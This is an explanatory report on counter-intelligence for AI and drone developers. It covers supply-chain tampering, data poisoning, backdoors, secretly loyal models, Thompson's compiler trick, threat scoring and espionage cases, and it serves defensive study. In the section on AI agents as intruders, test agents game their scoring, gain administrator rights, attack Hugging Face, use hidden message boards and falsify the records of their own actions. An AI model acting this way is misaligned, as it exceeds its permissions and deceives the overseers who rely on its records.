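# Counter-intelligence for autonomous systems: protecting AI developers and the software supply chain

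## How an autonomous system is made and where it can be tampered with

Counter-intelligence is the work of detecting and blocking attempts by hostile actors to spy on an organisation, recruit from it or sabotage it. Autonomous systems are machines and programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one, such as drones, driverless cars and AI agents. Each comes out of a long supply chain, which includes all the people, code, data, models, parts and services, inside and outside the company, that go into it. Someone who alters an early link in that chain can determine how the system behaves years later and far away.

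The term counter-intelligence comes from government. The American legal definition, in *Executive Order 12333* (as published by the U.S. Department of Defense), covers what agencies do to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" spying, sabotage and assassination on behalf of foreign powers, organisations or persons, or of international terrorists. A company's role is mostly to identify threats and protect against them, rather than to deceive or exploit foreign spies. Those threats include criminals, competitors and its own disloyal staff as well as states. AI companies have only recently begun to hire for this work. According to Revelio Labs workforce data reported in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic hired 33 people for counter-intelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, after 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22,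 up from nine, and the chip designer Nvidia hired 16.

Counter-intelligence staff guard against theft of secrets and tampering with the product. In information security terms, which Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply to AI in *AI Integrity*, theft breaks confidentiality and tampering breaks integrity. The defences against them overlap only partly. A company can protect its model from theft and still have trained it on pictures that an enemy supplied. Banerjee and Aarne think companies and governments give integrity far too little attention compared with confidentiality.

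The third concern is the recruitment of people, which serves the other two. Baker (2018), a lawyer with an FBI background, describes in *Artificial Intelligence* how foreign services recruit, co-opt or dupe individuals into helping them. People who are duped may never learn whom they helped, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell what is going on. *Help wanted*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI fired an engineer in October 2026 after finding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. The engineer is charged only with illegal recording and has pleaded not guilty. In Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, the defence lawyer points out that prosecutors have not charged the engineer with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state.

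### One drone, from design to update

One example of an autonomous system is a small reconnaissance drone that flies a route by itself and counts the vehicles on the roads below. It counts them using a camera and a vision model, an AI model that recognises things in pictures.

In the design stage, engineers, the customer and perhaps a few consultants decide what the drone must detect, the confidence level at which the model reports a vehicle, and what the drone does when it loses its radio link. The design documents are worth stealing because an opponent who learns what the camera misses at dusk can work out when to drive. Tampering at this stage is effective because everyone afterwards builds to the altered requirements. Someone might, for instance, weaken the requirement that the drone refuse updates of unknown origin.

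Then the company needs thousands of pictures, with and without vehicles. They come from its own test flights, vendors and public collections. Labellers mark where the vehicles are, and a program removes duplicates and bad frames. Anyone who supplies, labels or filters the pictures, or writes the labellers' instructions, can add pictures, change labels or let a whole class of pictures drop out. Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker can also tamper with the software that gathers the data. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a changed routing rule in this software can alter the make-up of a dataset while the sources and the training code stay unchanged.

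Training uses the pictures to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The training program gives the model a picture, compares its answer with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the answer, repeating this a very large number of times. Most drone makers start with a general vision model they have downloaded and train it further on their own pictures, so they take on whatever its makers, or anyone who tampered with their data, put into it. Banerjee and Aarne note that outsiders can poison the large public datasets used to train such general models, but have little control over whether the poisoned data survives filtering. Poisoning the smaller, mostly private datasets used in later training usually requires an insider.

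Machine-learning engineers run the training, often on rented computers that somebody else administers. Any of these people could edit the training script, add data late or damage the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a model swap, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real weights with the poisoned ones. Direct damage worries them less because developers save copies of the model during training and record the error of each, so a sudden jump in the error stands out.

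The model runs alongside ordinary software for steering, radio and reporting. The company's programmers write part of this software, usually with AI coding assistants, and download the rest as packages, which are reusable pieces of software from public registries such as PyPI and npm. Every package has at least one maintainer, a person with the right to change and publish it, and most packages depend on others. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that together could make up a complete AI system. The projects list 4,664 direct dependencies. Including the packages that those depend on in turn, the total is 11,508 packages, and the whole stack contains about 392 million lines of code. A drone carries only a fraction of that code, but the computers that prepare its data and train its model may well run much of the rest, which nobody at the company will have read.

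The next stage is the build pipeline, the automated steps that test the source code, turn it into a finished product and publish it. One of its tools is the compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Few people look after the pipeline, and it holds powerful credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to a computer system. A change made here reaches the drone without appearing in the source code. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that early in 2026 attackers used a compromised dependency in the pipeline of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models, to publish a release that stole its users' cloud credentials.

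Drone makers buy cameras, radios and flight controllers from suppliers, and many of these parts come with built-in software whose source code they never see. Factory workers, distributors, shippers and assemblers all handle the parts and could replace one or load other software onto it.

An autonomous system can still be tampered with after delivery, because it receives updates. Release engineers, update-server administrators and the operator's own technicians can replace the software or the weights on a drone that passed every acceptance test. Developers also train the next model on footage and other records from systems in the field, so an opponent on the ground who has never been near the company may gain some small influence over what that model learns.

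### Hashes and signatures

Much of the protection between stages depends on the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a slight change gives a very different one. Under SHA-256, the most common method, a file containing only the word "hello", with no line break, has a hash beginning 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the hash begins 185f8db3. The training team can record the hash of the drone's weights on Monday, and the team that loads the drones can compute it again on Friday. A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not who changed it or what the change does.

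An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the note. A digital signature addresses this by proving mathematically that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file. The company signs the weights with a secret key, and the drone carries the matching public key and refuses any file that fails the check. The attacker must then steal the secret key or get the signer to approve a bad file. The drone would accept a poisoned model signed this way because the signature is valid. Banerjee and Aarne still consider signing the saved copies and checking them at every stage the most promising defence against model swaps.

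A provenance record is a signed statement of where, how and from what source someone made a piece of software or a model. For much ordinary software, an outsider can check this statement by rebuilding the program from the same source and comparing hashes. This check does not work for trained models, because two training runs on the same data generally end with slightly different weights. As Cesarano and Monperrus stress, a matching hash therefore does not show whether the stated procedure produced the model.

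### Why nobody can read the fault in a model

If the drone's reporting software left out red lorries, a patient reviewer could find the line of code responsible. A reviewer could not do the same with the vision model, because its file is a list of millions of numbers, and training has spread whatever the model learned about lorries across a great many of them. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish "symbolic" files, such as scripts and configurations, from "trained" ones, whose behaviour a person cannot work out by inspection. Banerjee and Aarne note that a tool can flag a change in code, but a poisoned training example becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious mark in the finished file.

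Researchers can sometimes find a planted objective even if they can't see it by reading the model. They have techniques for examining a model's inner workings, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites earlier work that used them to recover planted objectives under controlled conditions. But this requires a deliberate search, with special tools and some idea of what to look for.

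### Four kinds of tampering

How hard the looking is depends on what the attacker has done to the model. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish four results.

Tampering can degrade a model's overall performance. For example, a drone that used to miss one vehicle in fifty might now miss one in five. Ordinary accuracy tests detect the drop, but they don't show whether an enemy or a bad batch of labels caused it.

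A systematic bias skews a model's output in the same direction everywhere. Banerjee and Aarne are thinking of political slant in language models, which testers can expose by asking repeatedly about sensitive topics, even if they disagree about what a neutral answer would be. The drone might similarly undercount one make of lorry, which is easier to settle because testers can compare its count with the true number on the road.

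A backdoor is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Banerjee and Aarne describe a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker on the battlefield, and then malfunctions or fails to engage its target. With a similar backdoor, the reconnaissance drone would count every vehicle except those with the marker on the roof. It could pass a test on a million pictures if none of them showed the marker.

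A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance one person's or state's interests across many situations. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls the person or state that benefits the "principal". A model that only draws boxes around lorries could hardly have such a loyalty. The model would need some grasp of who gains from what, such as a language model that plans the drone's missions, summarises its findings or writes its software. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish a backdoor from a secret loyalty by the model's ability, and think an attacker could use the same method to create either.

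There is no sharp line between a backdoor and a secret loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) proposes two scales, one for the range of conditions in which the model acts on its loyalty and one for how far the attacker has fixed its actions in advance. A backdoor with one trigger and one response is at the narrow end of both. Lamerton and Roger built a slightly broader loyalty into small open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The models encouraged extreme acts in favour of one politician only when users already held the right sort of extreme views, and behaved as normal assistants with everyone else. They acted on the loyalty in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

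People can therefore already build narrow loyalties into models. Banerjee and Aarne expected the full form, a model that schemes for its principal without needing a trigger, only from models more capable than those they had assessed. The position paper also mentions a publicly deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this alone does not show that anyone planted the habit.

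### Thompson's compiler

Faults that no one can find by reading source code are older than machine learning. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, built one into a compiler and described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

The compiler translated C programs and was itself written in C, so each new version had to be compiled by the old one. Thompson begins with a harmless effect of this. Suppose programmers want the compiler to accept a new abbreviation for the vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source once, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the 11 with the abbreviation, even in the passage that defines it. Each compiled version passes the number on to the next, although the number no longer appears in the source.

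Thompson then did the same with a backdoor. One addition to the compiler recognised the Unix login program and compiled it to accept a password chosen by Thompson as well as the user's own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so a second addition recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions when compiling it. After compiling once and installing the result, Thompson could remove both additions from the source. The source of login and the compiler then looked clean, but the installed compiler still put the backdoor into every new compiler built from it.

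"You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," Thompson concluded, and added that no amount of checking source code would help. Such faults are harder to detect in lower-level programs, and Thompson thought them almost impossible to detect in a processor's microcode. This matters for the drone because some of its parts are bought in. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software, which is an argument for counter-intelligence in a software company.

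David A. Wheeler's PhD dissertation describes a way to detect the kind of compiler backdoor Thompson described in his lecture. A checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If they match, the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in its source, unless both compilers contain the same backdoor. The method works only if the process gives identical results every time, and model training does not.

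This has become a problem because AI models now help to build their successors, as the compiler did. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a model with goals its developers did not intend could tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested a more modest case with three research agents that write code, score themselves on test tasks and then revise their own tools and instructions, while the underlying model stays the same. After the researchers tampered with the test tasks, later versions of the agents wrote insecure code on ordinary jobs unrelated to those tests.

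Unlike Thompson's trick, which worked every time, this attack sometimes failed. Several of the faults that Roesner and Kohno tried never took hold, and the attack worked on one of the three agents only after they had rewritten part of its internal instructions, which a real attacker in their scenario could not do. Faults that did take hold tended to remain through both further rounds of self-improvement on clean tasks and a general set of security tests. Only tasks that the researchers designed with the particular fault in mind had an effect, and they removed it completely from just one of the three agents.

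## Deciding what to protect and from whom

A small drone maker cannot protect all its images, software packages, parts and people equally well. A threat assessment helps it decide what to protect first. The assessors list the company's assets, the actors who might attack them and the routes those actors could use, then score each combination. The company spends first on defending against the combinations that score highest.

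### How to run a threat assessment

An asset is anything whose theft or alteration would hurt the company or its customers. MeriTalk's *NCSC Prioritizing Tech-Sector Reachout Efforts, China Threats* reports that the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises technology firms to start by identifying their "crown jewels", ranking them and committing to protect them. For each asset, the assessors should note separately what would happen if someone copied it and if someone changed it. A public collection of road pictures is worth nothing to a thief, but an altered copy could spoil the model. Theft is the greater worry for a test report on the camera's weaknesses.

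The entry for each actor covers what they want, what they can do and what holds them back. A way in is a route from an actor to an asset, such as a stolen password, a bought-in part or a talkative engineer. Ten assets, six actors and eight ways in make 480 combinations, but most are far-fetched and the assessors can cross them out. Each remaining combination should fit in one sentence, for example "a criminal uses an engineer's stolen password to reach the build pipeline".

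The assessors then estimate the likelihood and harm of the threat in each sentence, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and multiply the two. The Center also advises firms to keep a list of unexplained events, which gives the assessors a more reliable basis for their estimates than memory. After paying for a measure against the highest-scoring threat, they score again, because a good measure can greatly lower a threat's rank.

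### Who might tamper with a model

Banerjee and Aarne describe four actors who might tamper with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. They rate each actor's likelihood in words.

They consider states the most likely attackers. A state has a large budget, teams that can sustain an operation against a well-defended target, and zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. It can also recruit staff or compromise a supplier. But a state that gets caught damages its diplomatic relations and risks retaliation. It also has a limited stock of zero-days and may not want to waste one on a minor target, so a firm that matters little to foreign governments is somewhat safer.

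Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. Insiders already have access, and they know the systems and the gaps in the monitoring. But each is limited to their own access and skills, and they risk prosecution. It is unclear how much that risk deters them. The US Economic Espionage Act plainly covers an insider who works for a foreign government, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether computer-crime law covers an employee who corrupts a model through access the company granted. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about executives, who can override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence any internal review. Junior engineers have less power, but they handle the data and the weights every day and attract less attention.

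Terrorist groups have little money and moderate skills at best, so Banerjee and Aarne expect them to attempt only crude poisoning of public datasets. They think such an attempt is moderately likely, but less likely to succeed than one by a state. The last actor they consider is an AI agent with unintended goals that tampers with its successor's training. They judged that models at the time lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to do this, but might soon have them.

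These ratings are not based on incident counts or probabilities, and they concern frontier models. A drone firm can borrow the descriptions but has to supply its own scores. It also has to add criminals, whom Banerjee and Aarne leave out because tampering with a model is less profitable than stealing its weights or holding a company's files to ransom. They suggest a hypothetical exception in which someone poisons a model that investment funds rely on, buys the shares it will favour and profits when the funds buy them too. But the attacker could not be sure that the funds would follow the model, regulators watch for odd trading, and simpler financial crimes take less effort.

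What is known about criminal campaigns in 2026 mostly fits this view. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM took cloud credentials. CoinGeek's *Chinese hackers top threat to AI, IP tech firms* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike called technology the sector that online criminals target most. CrowdStrike listed the sector's attractions for criminals and states together, including financial gain, intelligence, ransomware and access to the supply chain.

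However, a stolen credential may allow more than the thief intends to do. A token that lets criminals read a firm's cloud storage may also let them replace the model weights kept there, and they can sell the token to someone who wants to do that. Criminals should therefore score low for tampering with the model and high for gaining the access that tampering requires.

### AI agents as intruders

Part of what Banerjee and Aarne had written about AI agents became outdated in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found one another through a shared internal store of software packages. They used it as a message board, posting more than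 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Nobody had told the agents to do this. Some of the test tasks had accidentally been made impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat the automated scoring. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents joined in even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

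The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), they found a flaw that gave them administrator rights over the package store. In early July they overloaded the store, causing an outage that led OpenAI to investigate. Redwood Research (2026), whose staff took part in METR's investigation, relays OpenAI's account that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

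The agents needed little access at the start, which is what matters most for a threat assessment. They set up the message board with only the permissions needed to install packages, which a coding agent at a drone firm would normally have too. A firm should therefore count every AI agent with an account as an insider. The agents also worked on ways to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found falsified passages, all of them small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so a firm needs some record of an agent's actions that the agent can't access.

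METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI, concentrated on a single week of events, and left much of the reading to AI agents that it calls often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says it noted any removal that mattered to its conclusions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and Redwood Research attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A drone firm that rents a commercial coding assistant would not have had the prototype on its network. The agents were also trying to get a passing mark, whereas the attack Banerjee and Aarne had in mind would plant goals in a successor model.

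### Who approaches defence contractors

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) publishes regular figures on foreign spying against companies. It oversees security at "cleared" contractors, which may handle classified information. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, these contractors submitted more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts. DCSA identified about 2,900 incidents from those reports in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026).

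The most common method, used in 28% of incidents, was what DCSA calls exploitation of experts. Someone invites a specialist to consult, review a paper or speak at a conference, and uses the occasion to try to learn what the specialist knows. Network intrusion also remained significant in several regions. The first contact came by email in 30% of cases, through an academic résumé in 15% and through a web form in 14%.

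Services and other products, electronics, and aeronautic systems together made up 41% of the reporting. These categories are broad, but DCSA also mentions that foreign entities pursued unmanned aircraft and AI-enabled software, both of which a drone firm makes.

East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 48% of the reporting and the Near East for 19%. In several regions the collectors were most often commercial entities, so a drone firm should include competitors, customers and would-be partners in its list of actors. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) warns of people who collect information through an academic or business position, sometimes unknowingly. It adds that China and Iran may pressure their citizens abroad to report on their research. But such collectors can also be US citizens, so nationality is a poor way to identify them.

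The ranking of methods can change quickly. A year earlier, DCSA (2026) had put résumé submissions first, at 28%, and exploitation of experts at 21%, so a firm that had prepared its staff only for suspicious job applicants would have been relying on an outdated ranking. Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* notes that electronics replaced software among the top three technologies over the same period.

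All these figures come from employees who reported contacts they found odd, so nobody can calculate from them how many contacts raised no suspicion. They also cover only cleared contractors, which excludes a civilian drone maker or an AI company without clearance. Because DCSA counts foreign entities seeking information or technology, the figures provide little information about ordinary criminals or resentful employees, and they do not measure tampering.

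Comparisons over time are also unreliable. In *Targeting U.S. Technologies* for fiscal year 2018, DCSA counted 6,026 suspicious contact reports from about 13,000 facilities, including only those where it saw at least an even chance that someone had tried to get unauthorised access or compromise an employee. Hostile contacts appear to have more than tripled if that count is compared with the 22,000 reports for 2025, but to have halved if it is compared with the 2,900 incidents. A DCSA official quoted in Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* gave different figures again, of 30,000 suspicious contacts a year and 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity.

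The number of approaches also doesn't measure how well the firms would resist one. *Industrial Security* (2026), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that DCSA had documented over 800 security violations and over 1,000 open vulnerabilities at cleared contractors in fiscal year 2025.

### Is sabotage rare, or does it go unnoticed?

There is plenty of public evidence of theft. In 2026 the US Department of Justice won its first conviction for stealing confidential AI technology for a foreign adversary's benefit, according to Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage*. That April the White House accused entities based mainly in China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distill American models on an industrial scale. Distilling a model means copying its abilities by training another model on its answers. CoinGeek also reports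 that the Chinese embassy rejected such accusations as smears and said that China opposes hacking.

Proven cases of hidden behaviour planted in a deployed model are much scarcer. Banerjee and Aarne give one. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put malicious text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne cite no confirmed case of a state doing the same, although one would have strengthened their argument that governments should take such attacks more seriously. They reason by analogy from older sabotage, such as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Triton malware, which targeted industrial control systems.

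One explanation for the missing cases is that successful sabotage goes unnoticed because few people look for backdoors. ODNI's *National Counterintelligence Strategy 2024* concedes that many Chinese, Russian and Iranian intelligence activities are never detected. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pentagon, FBI personnel-data breaches raise questions*, describes a Pentagon breach that exposed the personnel records of about 3 million people and went undetected for months, even though security teams have long experience of looking for such leaks. At OpenAI, an outage prompted the internal investigation about two months after the agents started using their message boards.

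The other explanation is that states rarely try. A stolen design is useful immediately, whereas poisoned public data may never have the intended effect. A state that uses an insider to poison private data may also lose that insider if the company finds out. Banerjee and Aarne considered sabotage that only degrades a model unlikely for the time being. They reasoned that the United States and China were not in an urgent race to build human-level AI and that AI was not yet instrumental in developing weapons. The second reason should give little reassurance to a company that makes military drones, because its product already contains AI.

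The lack of known cases is only limited evidence that states have not planted backdoors. If investigators found one planted backdoor in ten, to take an illustrative rate, the chance of finding none would be about 59% (0.9^5) if states had planted five, and about 4% if they had planted 30. The lack of known cases would then be good evidence against dozens of backdoors but almost none against a handful. If investigators found only one in a hundred, they would still have a 37% chance of finding none after a hundred attacks. Nobody knows the real rate, but Banerjee and Aarne think that testing a model's answers alone is unlikely to uncover a backdoor, which suggests that the rate is low.

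No known cases support the belief that sabotage is common. The argument that it is rare depends on what attackers stand to gain, and it seems the better argument for most firms, because attackers face the same costs and uncertainties whether or not anyone is looking for sabotage. It is weaker for a firm whose product a foreign army will have to face. For both kinds of firm, the assessors should write down a range for the likelihood of sabotage and check whether the ranking changes within it.

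### Scoring an invented drone firm

A hypothetical firm of 60 people writes software for drones that survey roads and farmland. It buys labelled pictures from a supplier and uses AI coding agents. Its assessors rate an attack's likelihood 5 if they expect it within a year, 4 within three years, 3 within ten, 2 within thirty, and 1 if it is less likely than that. A harm of 1 means losing an afternoon, 3 means losing a month's work or an important customer, and 5 means deaths or the end of the firm. The assessors multiply likelihood by harm to score five ways an attacker could get in, then score them again when the firm wins a contract for an army reconnaissance drone.

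| Way in | Civilian work only | With the army contract |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals an engineer's credentials | 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| A malicious package reaches the build pipeline | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| An AI coding agent breaks out of its task | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| A foreign service recruits or dupes an employee | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| The supplier's pictures contain a backdoor | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 5 = 10 |

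Stolen credentials rank first in both columns. Criminals want them whoever the customers are, and after the contract a spy could use them to alter software that soldiers depend on. Employees move from fourth to second because a foreign service now has a reason to approach them and DCSA's figures suggest that it would often start with an expert.

The malicious package drops to third although its score rises. Criminals who spread such packages usually take whatever they can from everyone who installs them, so the contract doesn't make an attack more likely, but it makes the stolen credentials worth more to a buyer. The coding agent's score does not change, since an agent trying to finish its task isn't targeting the army. It falls from third to last because the other threats have grown.

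The likelihood of 2 for the pictures is the least certain number. Changing it to 1 would lower that threat's score to 5 and put it last, while changing it to 4 would raise the score to 20 and tie it for second place with the recruited employee. The assessors cannot settle this from the public record, so they might take a cheap precaution now, such as asking the supplier to say who took and labelled the pictures, and put off the expensive ones until they know more.

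They spend first on protecting credentials. If this cuts the likelihood from 5 to 2, the score falls from 25 to 10, and the employees become the most urgent problem.

Multiplying likelihood by harm gives a threat with a likelihood of 1 and a harm of 5 the same score as one with a likelihood of 5 and a harm of 1. Yet a firm can tolerate losing an afternoon every year, and may not survive the rare but severe event. The assessors should therefore discuss every threat with a harm of 5 separately, whatever its total score. They should also do the second scoring when the firm bids for the contract, because a foreign service that reads a published shortlist can target the firms on it before the winner is chosen.

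## Recognising approaches to developers

After the imagined drone firm wins its army contract, its two most urgent threats are stolen credentials and employees whom a foreign service recruits or dupes. Both often start when a stranger contacts a developer.

Developers make good targets because of what their accounts allow and what they know. A maintainer can publish a new version of a package that thousands of companies will install without reading the code. An engineer at the drone firm can change the flight software, the training images or the weights, and keeps tokens on a laptop that let programs act in the engineer's name. Developers also know about weaknesses in the checks that an outsider can't find by scanning the network, such as which test fails so often that everyone ignores it and which colleague approves changes without reading them.

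Developers are easy to find. Public code repositories show who wrote each change, package registries list maintainers, and LinkedIn profiles give employers and specialities. Strangers often write to developers to report faults, offer jobs, propose talks or volunteer help. A few mean harm. The maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression package that most Linux systems include, gave publishing rights to a volunteer who later added a backdoor. But a maintainer who ignored every stranger would get no help, so developers need a way to check the strangers who contact them.

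### Recruits and dupes

A witting recruit knows that they are passing on secrets or altering a product for someone who has no right to ask, even if they are wrong about who that is. A deceived developer thinks they are doing something normal, such as joining a video call, and usually wants to help the company once they learn the truth. Recruits hide what they are doing, so warnings and advice do little to stop them, and the company has to rely on limiting what any one person can access.

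Some people are tricked into helping at first and later do so knowingly. IBTimes UK's *FBI Shuts Down 13 Chinese-Linked Fake Job Sites* describes sham consulting firms, active since at least November 2023, that advertised on ordinary freelance platforms for a "Senior Analyst" or an "International Affairs Consultant". They sought people with US security clearances and offered some of them large sums for written research. Investigators believe the payments were meant to build trust before the requests became more sensitive. Someone who has already taken money for several harmless reports may find it hard to refuse a more sensitive request, even after guessing who is paying.

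Counter-intelligence trainers usually group recruits' motives under the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, coercion and ego. A developer with debts might sell an access token. One who objects to military drones might leak the design. A foreign intelligence service might threaten a developer's relative, or threaten to reveal a smaller favour the developer did earlier. An engineer who has just missed a promotion might enjoy attention from a stranger who calls them the leading expert in their field.

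Research on known spies supports some of these motives better than others. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the US Defense Department, compared American citizens who began spying in different periods between 1947 and 2007. Of those who began after 1990, 80% received no payment. Divided loyalties, meaning attachment to another country or cause, had become a more common motive. Money therefore explains less than its first place in the acronym suggests, although some unpaid spies may have hoped for payment. Project Slammer, in which US agencies interviewed imprisoned spies, found evidence of ego as a motive. Many of the spies thought they were special, felt badly treated, and believed security rules did not really apply to them.

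Few of the known American cases involve coercion. But Herbig studied only American citizens, so this finding may be weak evidence about engineers with family in China or Iran, the people ODNI expects to face such pressure. Nearly all the research also concerns government secrets, and there are too few cases involving AI developers for a similar study.

Managers can use these motives to decide what help to offer employees, but not to identify spies, because debts, grievances and foreign relatives are common and spying is rare. An employee who can get a salary advance, or tell someone in confidence about a threat to a parent, has less reason to accept a stranger's offer of help.

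Herbig also found that two thirds of the spies who began after 1990 had volunteered. A firm that watches only for approaches from outside will miss employees who volunteer.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding may have been such an employee. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he first uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* dates the start of his talks about becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company to around June that year. The copying therefore seems to have begun slightly before the job talks, and the department's summary of the trial does not mention anyone asking him for the files.

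The company, Rongshu, offered Ding the post some months after the uploads began, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He visited the company in China in late 2022 and started attending investor meetings around December. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Zhisuan, and acting as its chief executive while still employed by Google. He did not tell Google about either company.

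The uploads continued until the spring of 2023 and came to more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said that an intern used Ding's identification card at Google to make him appear to be in the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China. Late in 2023 he applied to a Shanghai "talent plan", a government programme that funds people who bring technical skills to China. That December he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

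In January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing such secrets to benefit a foreign government (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026).

On 20 August, less than seven months after Ding's espionage conviction, the first in an AI case, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts. The evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The clearest sign of such an intention was his talent-plan application, which he made months after the copying stopped. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

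The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal Google's property. Another engineer, Gong Chenguang, received 46 months for stealing missile-detection secrets, in a case that California Insider also links to Chinese talent programmes. Ding's sentence is still short by comparison, so a firm should not count on the fear of prison to deter its staff.

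The theft took little skill and went on for almost a year. Ding's colleagues could hardly have recognised an approach, because start-up job offers are common in Silicon Valley. The records held better clues, such as large file transfers to a personal account and a badge that opened a door in California while its owner was logged in from China. A program can look for that kind of mismatch automatically. Requiring staff to declare outside positions also helps, mainly because a breach gives the company grounds to ask questions early.

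The OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder also faces no charge of working for a foreign state. So neither case yet proves that a foreign service recruited an AI developer, though both are evidence of insider risk at AI companies.

### The axios maintainer

Public evidence that developers have been deceived is much stronger. In March 2026 attackers took over axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to send requests over the web. In *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, Solar Designer (2026) reproduced much of the account that lead maintainer Jason Saayman wrote afterwards.

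About two weeks before the attack, someone contacted Saayman posing as the founder of a real company. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with channels that carried what looked like the company's LinkedIn posts, and with profiles for its staff and other open-source maintainers. Then they arranged a Microsoft Teams meeting, which several people seemed to attend. During the meeting, Saayman saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, assuming it was part of Teams. It was a remote access trojan, a program that gives someone else control of the computer.

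The trojan gave the attackers Saayman's credentials for npm, the registry that distributes axios. At 00:21 UTC on 31 March they published a version of axios that pulled in a malicious package, and about 40 minutes later they did the same to an older line of axios that many programs still used. npm removed both versions at 03:15. They had time to infect machines in those three hours because axios has nearly 100 million downloads a week and much of the installing is automatic. VentureBeat reports that the security company Huntress saw the first infection after 89 seconds and confirmed at least 135 among its customers. OpenAI was also affected.

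Users noticed within about an hour and posted warnings on the project's public page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. A second maintainer then raised the alarm and contacted npm directly. According to Datadog Security Labs, this maintainer had fewer rights than the stolen account and could not revoke its access. Anyone who reports a takeover should therefore use a channel that the stolen account doesn't control, such as a telephone call.

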